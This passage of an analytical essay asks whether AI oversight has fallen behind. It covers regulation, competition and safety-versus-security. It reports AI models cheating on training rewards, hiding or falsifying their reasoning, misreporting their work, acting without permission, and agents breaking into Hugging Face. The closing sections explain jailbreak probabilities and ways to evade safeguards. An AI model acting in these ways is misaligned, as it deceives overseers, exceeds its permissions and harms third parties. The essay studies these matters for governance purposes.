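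As a partial remedy, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, to "embedded evaluators", outside staff with ongoing access much like that of employees. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. By November, Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The arrangement is voluntary and covers one company, which could presumably end it.

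### Money and staff

Public overseers also need staff who can understand the information they receive. The United Nations panel says that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to follow rapid changes in AI and adapt their rules, and that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

Britain's AI Security Institute is one of the better-equipped public evaluators. In October 2026 the government announced an additional £120 million for it (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The UN panel puts the capital spending of the largest cloud and data centre companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, at roughly $150 billion in 2023 and a projected $770 billion in 2026, the latter several thousand times the institute's additional funding.

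The ratio is striking, but it doesn't prove the institute has too little money. Much of the $770 billion buys chips and data centres that serve customers, and testing a model costs far less than serving it to a billion people. It would be fairer to compare the number of people working on safety, inside and outside companies, with the number working on making models more capable. Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying, addressing and explaining AI's risks. Without numbers, nobody can compare that fraction with another company's or see whether it is shrinking.

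The same British package shows how public science can come to rely on the companies. A new AI Biosecurity Lab will receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab's job is to detect biological threats, not to inspect the two companies, but a government may still find it harder to be strict with companies whose credits keep one of its laboratories running.

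### The cost of waiting

Suppose two companies would both rather test their next model for another six months. If only one waits, it loses customers and investors to the other. Each therefore does better by releasing early, whatever the other does, and both end up with less testing than they wanted. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and in July 2026 Axios used the term to describe the AI companies' position.

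Amodei and Karpf disagree about much else, but both warn that competition between AI companies can be dangerous. Amodei writes that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom" that worsens AI's risks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, calls a race between a few unencumbered companies "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". But Karpf rejects the idea that the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive proposed slowing the race down.

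Amodei also thinks that competition can improve safety, in what he calls a "race to the top". When recruits join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. He concedes that this works better for a company in the lead, and that such a company also speeds up the whole field.

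AI companies do sometimes pause or delay training. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the July break-in forced the company to pause its own model training. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security. Both accounts come from the companies themselves, but they show that competitive pressure has limits.

This premise rests more on inference than the other three. It follows from the companies' incentives, and the people who face those incentives say they feel them, but this doesn't show how much competition has reduced testing. Records of how long each company tested each model would help, especially if they showed that testing got shorter whenever a rival was about to release something.

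If AI companies slowed down together, none would fall behind the others by waiting, but competition law generally discourages rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

### Insiders who want to slow down

A week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had more than 1,200 signatures on the first day and 1,324 by early August, according to Willison (2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed it. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). In automated development, AI systems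 do much of the work of building their successors.

The letter asks for tools to slow AI development but leaves open when to use them. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes them as tools for use "if it ever becomes necessary". In a statement supporting the letter, reprinted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, OpenAI placed the likely need for a slower pace "at some point in the future". Signing the letter therefore does not necessarily mean believing that oversight has already failed.

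Amodei went further in September and said that companies must slow down now, for two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to speed up AI development, making progress drastically faster since about the summer. The second was the Hugging Face break-in. It did little economic damage, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a forecast by someone with unusual access to the technology.

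Campaigners called for a pause in 2023. Amodei still thinks it made little sense at the time, because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, and researchers would have learned little from the extra months. He compares it to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He says researchers could learn a lot from today's models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His objection to the 2023 pause is reasonable if its purpose was research, but it is weaker for lawmakers, who could have used the time to hire experts and write rules.

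In his November essay, Amodei calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He instead proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a controlled pace for the most advanced models.

Later that month Mills, a reporter at Axios, spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees felt executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

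Mills's sources gave technical reasons. Developers improve models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, which can include bypassing safety rules. Researchers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but the sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes conceal that reasoning or write a misleading version. If so, one of the main ways to catch a bad plan is becoming less reliable while models become more able to carry one out.

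Most insiders have something to gain or lose. Warning that a product is dangerously powerful can also advertise its power, and new rules can burden small competitors more than large ones. Mills's two dozen sources were anonymous and too few to establish what thousands of their colleagues think. But employees who say their company shouldn't release its best product are arguing against their own financial interest.

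Public officials outside the companies have reached a similar view. At the end of November, the AI Security Institute's two directors wrote to the British prime minister (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The institute told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute sells no models, so its judgement is more useful here than another warning from a chief executive.

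### Release and internal use

In at least one clear case, companies released models before anyone could fully judge them. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers tested whether new models could give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. The developers could not rule it out, and they released the models with additional safeguards.

Mills describes a different situation in November 2026, in which Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. An OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow the company's releases. If the companies withhold these models until they understand them, the conclusion that oversight has fallen behind is wrong for the systems that cause the most worry.

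But a model can do harm before its release. Unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face break-in, and companies use such models for their own research. As the Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It is therefore more accurate to argue that companies *use* systems before anyone can judge them. This is also more troubling for overseers, because a regulator who inspects models only when they go on sale would be too late to prevent such harm, and outsiders know least about unreleased models.

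Neither version of the argument shows that any particular model is dangerous. A model that nobody can assess may turn out to be harmless, so the argument shows at most that companies and the public are taking a risk of unknown size.

### Ethical oversight

The argument works less well for ethical questions such as consent. A company that copies medical records or an artist's pictures to train a model knows at that moment whether it asked permission, without needing years of evidence from users. Faster progress in AI does lead to more copying without permission, because developers want more data.

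Outsiders can't see the training data. Private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, according to the United Nations panel, so decisions about training data mostly happen inside private firms. Developers may not know everything they have collected either. Researchers have found that some training datasets accidentally included child sexual abuse material. Collingridge's dilemma applies once training is over, because a developer can't easily remove one patient's records from a finished model.

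Some companies employ ethics staff to raise such objections early, but can close these teams whenever they choose. In March 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had closed its ethics and society team, which had about 30 members in 2020, though it kept a separate office for responsible AI. The case shows how easily a company can remove internal oversight when it is in a hurry to put new models into its products, though one old case can't show what has happened across the industry.

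Written principles are more durable but often have no force. The UN panel counts more than 40 types of governance instrument, including codes of ethics and voluntary commitments by developers. Some have no way to measure whether they work, and others measure only inputs, such as training programmes. The panel warns that governance may become symbolic as a result.

Safety commitments can have the same weakness. In September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At the launch the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns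 day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei is more positive, and notes that the accord advocates steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

Some ethical oversight is mandatory, however. The UN panel cites an analysis of more than 700 decisions by European data protection authorities, which found that human rights considerations effectively guide the authorities' work. These authorities and their powers predate ChatGPT. The panel concludes that most of the instruments needed to govern AI already exist and that the open question is how to apply them. On consent, at least, the delay seems to be mainly in enforcement. Each company could provide a simple check on its own ethics reviews by publishing how many products its reviewers had delayed, changed or stopped.

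## The argument that the gap is overstated or misdescribed

The UN panel thinks most of the instruments needed to govern AI already exist. Many people who doubt that oversight has fallen behind start from a similar view but make different arguments. Some legal scholars think general law can handle AI, and two Princeton computer scientists think AI spreads slowly enough for institutions to adapt. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, warns that new rules would mostly protect the biggest AI companies. The AI Now Institute, a research group very critical of those companies, objects to calling the gap a delay, because it thinks companies and governments chose it.

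### Fraud is still fraud

Tricking a clerk into transferring money is fraud, whether or not a chatbot wrote the email. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, applied this reasoning to AI in September 2024, when it announced a group of cases called Operation AI Comply. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said there was "no AI exemption from the laws on the books". The cases were against a company whose AI tool let customers create fake reviews, a seller of "AI Lawyer" services, and companies that promised people AI would help them make money from online shops.

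The FTC has also acted on matters other than false advertising. The FTC (2025) lists orders that stop companies from training models on "ill-gotten data" and a complaint it referred to the Justice Department about the risks Snapchat's chatbot poses to young users. Benesch, an American law firm, notes that the agency continued to bring AI cases after the change of administration in 2025.

General laws can cover new technology because they describe conduct and harm rather than equipment. In a negligence case, for example, a court can ask whether a hospital took reasonable care in giving its patients a chatbot. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that the best tools for governing technology are those of the common law, which judges develop case by case, and that "it is not the law that needs bolstering for the future". Fairfield likewise writes in *Runaway Technology* that "[l]aw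 can keep up."

The Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses gives a more careful account. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, divides the legal problems that follow technological change into four kinds, all of which arise with AI:

- No existing rule may deal with a new activity. Nobody needed a duty to test chatbots for help with biological weapons until there were chatbots that might give it.
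- It may be unclear how an existing rule applies. If a chatbot gives a patient the wrong dose, lawyers can argue over whether the answer was a faulty product or bad advice.
- A rule may cover too much or too little. A ban on sharing someone's intimate photographs may not cover a generated image.
- A rule may become obsolete. Letting banks accept a customer's voice as proof of identity makes little sense once anyone can clone a voice.

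On this account, some areas of law have kept up with AI better than others. Fraud law needed little or no change to cover AI scams, while the law on fake images may have needed a lot. Anyone who says that the law has fallen behind should therefore specify which law and which of the four problems they mean.

But the FTC's own cases show how uncertain existing law can be. Deceiving customers with a fake review was clearly illegal, but the commissioners disagreed on whether the law also covered the company that supplied the tool, and they approved the complaint against it by only three votes to two. According to Morrison Foerster's *FTC Rolls Out Targeted AI Enforcement*, the two dissenters called the harm speculative because the complaint did not allege that anyone had posted the reviews or relied on them. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, became the FTC's chair in January 2025.

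A bigger limitation is that general law mostly takes effect after someone has been hurt. The patient can sue over the wrong dose, but would need evidence about how the developer trained and tested the model, most of which is in the developer's files. Fraud and negligence law also gives outsiders no general right to examine a model before anything goes wrong. So the objection shows that existing law applies to AI companies, but it doesn't show that overseers can judge a new model before people use it.

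### Slow diffusion

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that people confuse the speed of AI research with the speed of its effects. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to be like electricity and the internet, which were important but changed society gradually, and because they expect people to remain in control of it.

*AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes invention, innovation and diffusion. Invention produces new methods and capabilities, such as LLMs, and innovation turns these into products. Diffusion is the spread of those products, first to early adopters and then more widely as people and organisations change how they work. Narayanan's slides on the paper use an AI code editor as an example of a product and point to a "big gap between models and products". A rising test score is evidence of progress only in invention.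 On this view, most benefits and harms come at later stages, which gives institutions time to notice problems and respond.

Their main historical example is the electric factory. Owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they had redesigned the building and the work around it, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays wherever a mistake could be serious, because hospitals and banks have good reasons to be cautious. In May 2025 they extended the argument to artificial general intelligence, writing that "there is no capability threshold that will lead to sudden impacts". CSET's work on incident records gives them some support, since it found only a weak link between a system's capability and the amount of harm it did.

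Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated a version of the objection that over a billion people already use conversational AI every week. They cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it only occasionally, so it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. A billion weekly users are therefore compatible with modest changes to the economy, and the Danish employment data are what they would expect.

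But working hours are a poor measure of exposure to harm, because a patient can get the wrong dose by asking a single question. A hospital may need a year of procurement, training and legal advice before it uses a chatbot that the patient can open at home in seconds. Many Americans already use chatbots for therapy, and clinics did not have to reorganise first. Swindlers and other malicious users don't have to wait for compliance approval either.

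Slow diffusion gives even less protection when the developer is the first user. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before there was a finished product to diffuse. Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay more than a year before that. Their historical examples include no real equivalent, because an experimental electric motor in one company's workshop could not damage another company's factory.

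A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss one another's work, points out that the essay's argument "does not extend" to laws on current harms such as misinformation and deepfakes. So someone can agree with Narayanan and Kapoor and still want much stricter rules for nudifying apps. A less persuasive reply is *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, which suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it has no bearing on whether Narayanan and Kapoor are right.

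Their objection weakens the claim that AI gains users quickly, at least for organisations such as hospitals, courts and power companies. Overseers probably have longer to prepare for AI in those places than benchmark scores suggest. They don't have that extra time for consumer chatbots, deepfakes or the experiments that developers run on their own computers.

### Early rules and regulatory capture

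Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, accepts that technology outpaces regulation (the "pacing problem") but is not very troubled by it. He has long defended "permissionless innovation", the principle that people should be free to try new technologies unless there is a strong case that they will cause serious harm. In *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (Technology Liberation Front, 2018), he called the pacing problem "the great equalizer in debates over technological governance", because it forces governments to rethink how they regulate. They may, for example, turn to guidelines and voluntary standards, which are easier to revise than statutes.

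Half of the evidence dilemma is the fear that an early rule will entrench the wrong remedy. Dickinson thinks early rules have done this repeatedly, from the printing press and the elevator to ChatGPT. In Dickinson's account, new technologies provoke "wonder, then fear, then legislation", and the legislation protects established companies, discourages experiments and replaces old legal principles with "bespoke but brittle rules".

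Rules can protect established companies because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If every developer had to pay $5 million a year for audits, OpenAI could easily afford it, but a start-up with ten employees might close. A large company may therefore welcome a rule that hurts its competitors more. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

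In October 2025, Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto czar, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025). He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups. In March 2026 he said that Anthropic wanted a "permissioning regime in Washington for chips and models", which the conservative advocacy site MRC Free Speech America (2026) quoted approvingly.

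In September, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down, but to stop asking for a suspension of competition law "so you can form a cartel", according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He thinks product liability and market pressure already discipline the companies, and he opposes an approval process that would replace liability. The European Union also relies partly on liability. From 9 December 2026, its rules treat standalone software as a product, so someone harmed by defective software does not have to prove that the developer was careless.

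Amodei responded to the charge of regulatory capture in August. He said that whether regulation restrains companies or protects them "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of", and that Anthropic tries very hard to propose rules that slow down frontier AI companies (Fortune, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, 2026). His later proposals partly support this claim. One would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. This rule would slow the leading companies most, because a start-up without a frontier model would have nothing to wait for.

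Sacks called that plan regulatory capture as well, according to the Axios reporting in AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits on frontier* (2026). He has a point about competition among the leaders. If every frontier company must wait, the company in front can more easily stay there, and Anthropic was in front when Amodei began calling for a slowdown. But a self-interested proposal can still be a good one. It is more useful to ask who bears the cost and whether a small company could comply. Legislators can limit the fixed costs by exempting developers below a certain size.

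People with no AI company to protect also fear regulatory capture and want oversight. Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, wants outside evaluators "without these companies just capturing regulation for their benefit", in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Delaying regulation can also protect incumbents. Collingridge's dilemma implies that if a rule were written in ten years, everyone would already depend on a few companies, which would be much better placed to shape it.

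Thierer, Dickinson and Sacks give good reasons to write AI rules cautiously, but they don't show that overseers can keep up. Their argument is compatible with all four premises of the case that oversight has fallen behind. They challenge the further inference that because a gap exists, new regulation would close it.

### The model OpenAI did not release

If governments hold back, AI safety depends largely on whether companies restrain themselves. Sacks told CBS News that fears about AI were "becoming a panic" and that developers were responsible for the safety of their technology (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Two weeks later, OpenAI provided the best evidence so far that a company's internal checks can work.

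On 28 September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told The Wall Street Journal that it was also more deceptive, and did not always tell users truthfully what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to continue a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. The Journal's report, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), called the cancellation a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety.

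OpenAI cancelled the release of a new model at an awkward time, one day before its annual developer conference, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar". A company that always put speed first would probably have released it and promised to fix the problems later.

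OpenAI also slowed down in the summer. It paused some frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in and held back certain larger training runs until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. It announced further pauses in mid-August, only days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough to carry on, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes. In a simple prisoner's dilemma, OpenAI would not have paused while its main rival kept going.

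The delay to the original Astra model was short, however. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in the model and would expand its testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It launched GPT-6 Astra less than a month later, on 3 September. By then it had concluded that the model was at the critical level, meaning it could potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI limited the most powerful cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports.

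OpenAI released, with restrictions, a model that could be very useful to a malicious hacker, and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which misled its users. This may have been sensible, because a company can restrict who uses a dangerous ability, but such restrictions do little about a model that doesn't follow its instructions. The decision also fits OpenAI's commercial interests. Customers don't want an agent that misreports its work, so an honest company with no interest in safety might have withheld Astra too. A harder test of OpenAI's commitment to safety would be a model that served its customers well and put only other people at risk.

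OpenAI's written rules leave its executives a lot of discretion. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, which covers the most dangerous capabilities, an internal safety group makes recommendations that the company's leadership "can approve or reject", and a board committee oversees the decisions. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI also wrote that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of that clause, which comes close to a written admission that a competitor's behaviour can lower OpenAI's standards.

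The academics who commented through the Science Media Centre welcomed the decision but didn't want to rely on it. Barez said such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process, and that outsiders need a way to find out how the company made them. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science, found the debate odd, since nobody asks whether a carmaker should sell cars with brakes that sometimes fail. He added that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Without the test results, outsiders can't tell how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell below the bar or whether earlier models had cleared it comfortably.

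The case therefore weakens the premise that companies that wait lose out to competitors, but doesn't refute it. One company gave up a single release, and nobody has published what it lost by doing so. Overseers also remain as dependent on developers as before, because everything they know about the decision came from OpenAI.

### The gap as a political choice

If OpenAI can cancel a model a few weeks before its launch, it is misleading to describe AI as simply outpacing society. The AI Now Institute makes a broader version of this point. Its *Artificial Power*, published in June 2025, rejects the idea that the industry's current path is "inevitable". The institute's *A Roadmap for Action* criticizes optimists and pessimists alike for treating people as "passive witnesses" to technology, and calls the dispute over AI "a fight about power, not progress".

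From this point of view, Amodei's comparison of governments to the slow-talking Treebeard flatters both politicians and companies, because it suggests that politicians are doing their best and that companies can't help being fast. The AI Now Institute would say instead that companies decide what to build and release, and that governments decide whether to let them. The institute also says that AI often doesn't work well on its own terms, a remark that has dated quickly, but it says its argument holds whether or not the technology works.

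American politics in 2025 and 2026 offers a good deal of support for this argument. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety", as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recalls. He was announcing a deliberate policy. By September 2026 the heads of AI companies were asking for rules, but Trump and Congress were in no hurry to write them, according to PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Slow institutions can't be the whole explanation for the gap when a government says openly that it prefers not to act.

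In August 2026 the EU gained powers to inspect AI models, restrict their access to its market and fine their providers, according to a CNBC report republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Lieu, a Democratic congressman, was still trying to pass a bill that would require companies to be able to shut down their models. The EU and the US faced the same technology at the same time, so its speed can't explain why only the EU had those powers. The EU's powers were only weeks old, however, and may go unused.

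Sacks, who is on the other side of politics from the AI Now Institute, also denies that the AI companies are helpless. He told Anthropic and OpenAI that they *are* the frontier, and that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence is for them to agree not to build it. But he would leave that decision with the companies, while the institute wants the public to take it from them.

Political will alone would not close the gap, because a government that decided tomorrow to supervise AI strictly would still be short of expert staff and reliable tests.

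But governments could change much of the rest. Legislators could give evaluators a right to see unreleased models, which would make them less dependent on what developers choose to share. They could also require all the leading companies in their market to wait together. The objection is weakest against the premise that evidence arrives slowly. A law can't make it possible to do a sound study of a model's harms in a week, but it could stop a company from releasing the model to a billion people before researchers have tested it.

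## The argument for different safeguards against malicious and unintended harm

Some researchers conclude that malicious and unintended harm need different safeguards, different tests and often different people in charge, mainly because adversaries, unlike faults, adapt to the defences against them. A law that makes companies test a model before release has to specify what they should test for. Testing a chatbot on thousands of ordinary medical questions would show how often it gives patients the wrong dose, but would show little about what a swindler could get it to produce.

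### Faults and adversaries

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, explain the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may garble the message, so Alice adds a checksum, a short number calculated from the text. Bob repeats the calculation, and if he gets a different number, he knows something went wrong. This works well because the text and the number very rarely still match after noise has changed them. But it is useless against Eve, who intercepts the message, rewrites it and calculates a new checksum. To stop her, Alice needs a code that depends on a key only she and Bob know.

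Safety engineering deals with unintended problems like the noise, while security engineering deals with deliberate attackers like Eve. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses airlines as an example. Their safety rules cover the condition of aircraft and the procedures for flying them, and their security measures include screening passengers and reinforcing cockpit doors. Airlines need both because a well-maintained aircraft can still be hijacked, and security measures don't prevent mechanical failures.

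An industry can be good at preventing unintended harm without being good at preventing malicious harm. American medical device makers already had to manage safety risks, but in 2014 the Food and Drug Administration had to issue guidance to make sure they considered cybersecurity as well. Congress made this a legal requirement in 2022. Research funding for AI has been divided the same way. The US National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning systems excluded work on adversaries, which the military research agency DARPA funded separately.

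Qi and colleagues suspected that AI developers were neglecting security. They searched Meta's 2023 technical report on its Llama 2 model and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, with none of the five in a discussion of AI security. A word count is weak evidence, and companies have published much more about attacks since then.

Lin and colleagues include deliberate misuse under "security", which can be confusing because the word often means protecting the system itself. A swindler who asks a chatbot for a business email hasn't attacked the chatbot. The choice of safeguard, however, depends on whether somebody is working against it.

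When nobody is trying to cause harm, the risk of a known fault stays fairly stable. Engineers can use past data to estimate how often it will occur, and work to reduce that rate. Adversaries look for whatever the engineers missed, so past data are a poor guide to what they will do next. Qi and colleagues express the difference mathematically. If L is the harm from a given input, a safety engineer tries to minimise the average of L over the inputs people normally send. A security engineer tries to minimise the maximum of L over all the inputs an attacker could choose, which is a minimax problem. The average can be low even when the maximum is very high, because ordinary users almost never send the worst input. A failure that occurs once in a million ordinary uses may occur every time for an attacker who knows how to cause it.

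### A thousand failures and a thousand tries

Suppose a chatbot answers a billion questions a day and gives one dangerous answer per million, or about 1,000 a day. Lowering the failure rate reduces the expected number of dangerous answers in proportion, so halving the rate would cut it to 500. Connected failures, such as everyone who asks about a certain medicine getting the same wrong dose, would make the daily totals vary more but would not change the expected number.

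Suppose a safeguard against dangerous requests fails once in 1,000 tries. Someone who makes n independent tries, each with probability p of success, will succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. That is about 63% for 1,000 tries and 95% for 3,000. So a safeguard that works 99.9% of the time will probably fail against a patient attacker who needs only one success. If the developer halves the failure rate to 1 in 2,000, the chance of success in 1,000 tries falls to 39%, but the attacker can get back to 63% by using software to make 2,000 tries automatically.

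This calculation assumes that every try has the same chance, whatever happened on the others. In practice that is often false:

- A safeguard may respond to the same request in the same way every time. Repeating the request then gains nothing, and the attacker's chance stays at 1 in 1,000.
- An attacker who learns from each refusal can do better than 63%.
- A developer that closes an account after 50 suspicious tries cuts the attacker's chance to about 5%. But someone who can open 20 accounts is back to 1,000 tries.

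The average can also hide a single weak point. If 999 of 1,000 ways to phrase a forbidden request never work and one always does, the average failure rate is still 1 in 1,000. If 1,000 curious users each picked a phrasing at random, about one would get a harmful answer. An attacker who tried all 1,000 would be certain to succeed, and could then reuse the phrasing or sell it to others. A method of getting round a model's safeguards is called a jailbreak. The most valuable kind is a universal jailbreak, which works on almost any question.

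Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, looked for a way to predict such failures. Developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of questions, but a popular model answers billions a day. The researchers, most of whom worked at Anthropic, asked several versions of Claude for instructions on making dangerous substances. They estimated the probability that each request would produce a harmful answer, which was often small but not zero even when the model usually refused. They used the ten highest probabilities to forecast the highest one in a much larger set of requests. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. They also found that the overall risk could be high even when no single request was likely to produce a harmful answer.

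These forecasts depend on later questions resembling the ones in the test. That is a fair assumption for patients, who don't change their questions because a developer has run a test. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that adversaries may change theirs, and studied only attackers who did not adapt. The method is therefore more trustworthy for forecasting unintended harm than malicious harm.

Considering only the worst case can also set too high a standard for safeguards. An attacker with unlimited time and money could probably beat any current safeguard, but real criminals have limited amounts of both. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) accounts for this by modelling a novice with less than $30,000. It uses estimates of how long such a person would keep trying, how their chance of success grows with time, and how long it takes to get round the safeguards. A safeguard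 can be good enough without being unbreakable if getting round it takes more effort than most attackers will make.

Most of the misuse that Marchal and colleagues recorded in 2023 and early 2024 took little technical skill, so a safeguard that an expert can beat quickly might still stop many ordinary swindlers. Such a safeguard may also help prevent accidents. Qi and colleagues cite a finding from image recognition that a defence attackers had already beaten still helped a system cope better with ordinary distortions.

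So developers should report at least two separate measures, the rate of failure in normal use and the time and money a skilled person needs to get around the safeguards. A hospital would learn too little about wrong doses, and a bank too little about fraud, from a single safety score that combined the two.

### Honest and dishonest users

The patient wants the right dose, so they have every reason to answer truthfully if the chatbot asks about their weight, kidneys or other medicines. Missing information is a common cause of mistakes. Shah and colleagues note that medical staff often pass on important facts orally, so an AI system that sees only digital records may decide badly. Asking an honest user another question may be enough to solve the problem.

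If the chatbot asks whether the swindler really works for the company, the swindler will say yes. Swindlers can also avoid suspicion by rewording a request or splitting it into harmless-looking steps. Bengio and colleagues list both methods among the ways people still get round safeguards.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who later wrote "AI as Normal Technology", think this limits what any model can do about misuse. In *AI safety is not a model property*, a post on their newsletter AI Snake Oil, they point out that "phishing emails are just regular emails!" The model never sees the page behind the link, so the only sure way to stop it from writing phishing emails is to stop it from writing any emails. Hoffmann describes the same trade-off for code, where restrictions meant to prevent malware can make ordinary programs worse.

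Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever the user plans to do with them. It therefore makes sense to train models to refuse to produce them. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, puts more weight on such cases. It argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. The two posts differ mostly in emphasis, and neither gives much reason to think that a model could recognise a swindler who hides their intent well.

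Honest users can't always tell whether an answer is right. Bengio and colleagues use the example of whether a doctor should prescribe warfarin, a blood thinner, to a 75-year-old woman with an irregular heartbeat, high blood pressure, chronic kidney disease and a history of falls. The irregular heartbeat puts her at risk of a stroke, but her other conditions complicate the choice. Even the people who rate a model's answers during training may struggle to judge the advice. A layperson has little chance of doing so, which means the safeguard has to include somebody with medical knowledge.

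Testers also have to work differently for the two kinds of harm. They can measure how often a chatbot gives the wrong dose by having pharmacists check its answers to a large sample of real questions. But they have to lie to it as a swindler would to find out whether it will help one. Shah and colleagues recommend giving testers who pose as attackers extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a weakened version to attack, because real attackers may put in much more effort than a company's staff can.

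### Correction and deterrence

A warning can prevent an accident because the user wants to avoid the accident too. Qi and colleagues list calibration among the properties of a safe system. A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. If such a chatbot has low confidence in its answer about a dose, it would tell the patient to ask a pharmacist, and most patients would have good reason to do so.

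Once an accident has happened, the remedy is to correct the fault and help the people it affected. Hoffmann recommends that deployers set up procedures for complaints and redress, with a person reviewing decisions that AI helped make. In the Arkansas home-care case, people had complained repeatedly before the lawsuit exposed the error, so a working complaints procedure might have revealed it much earlier.

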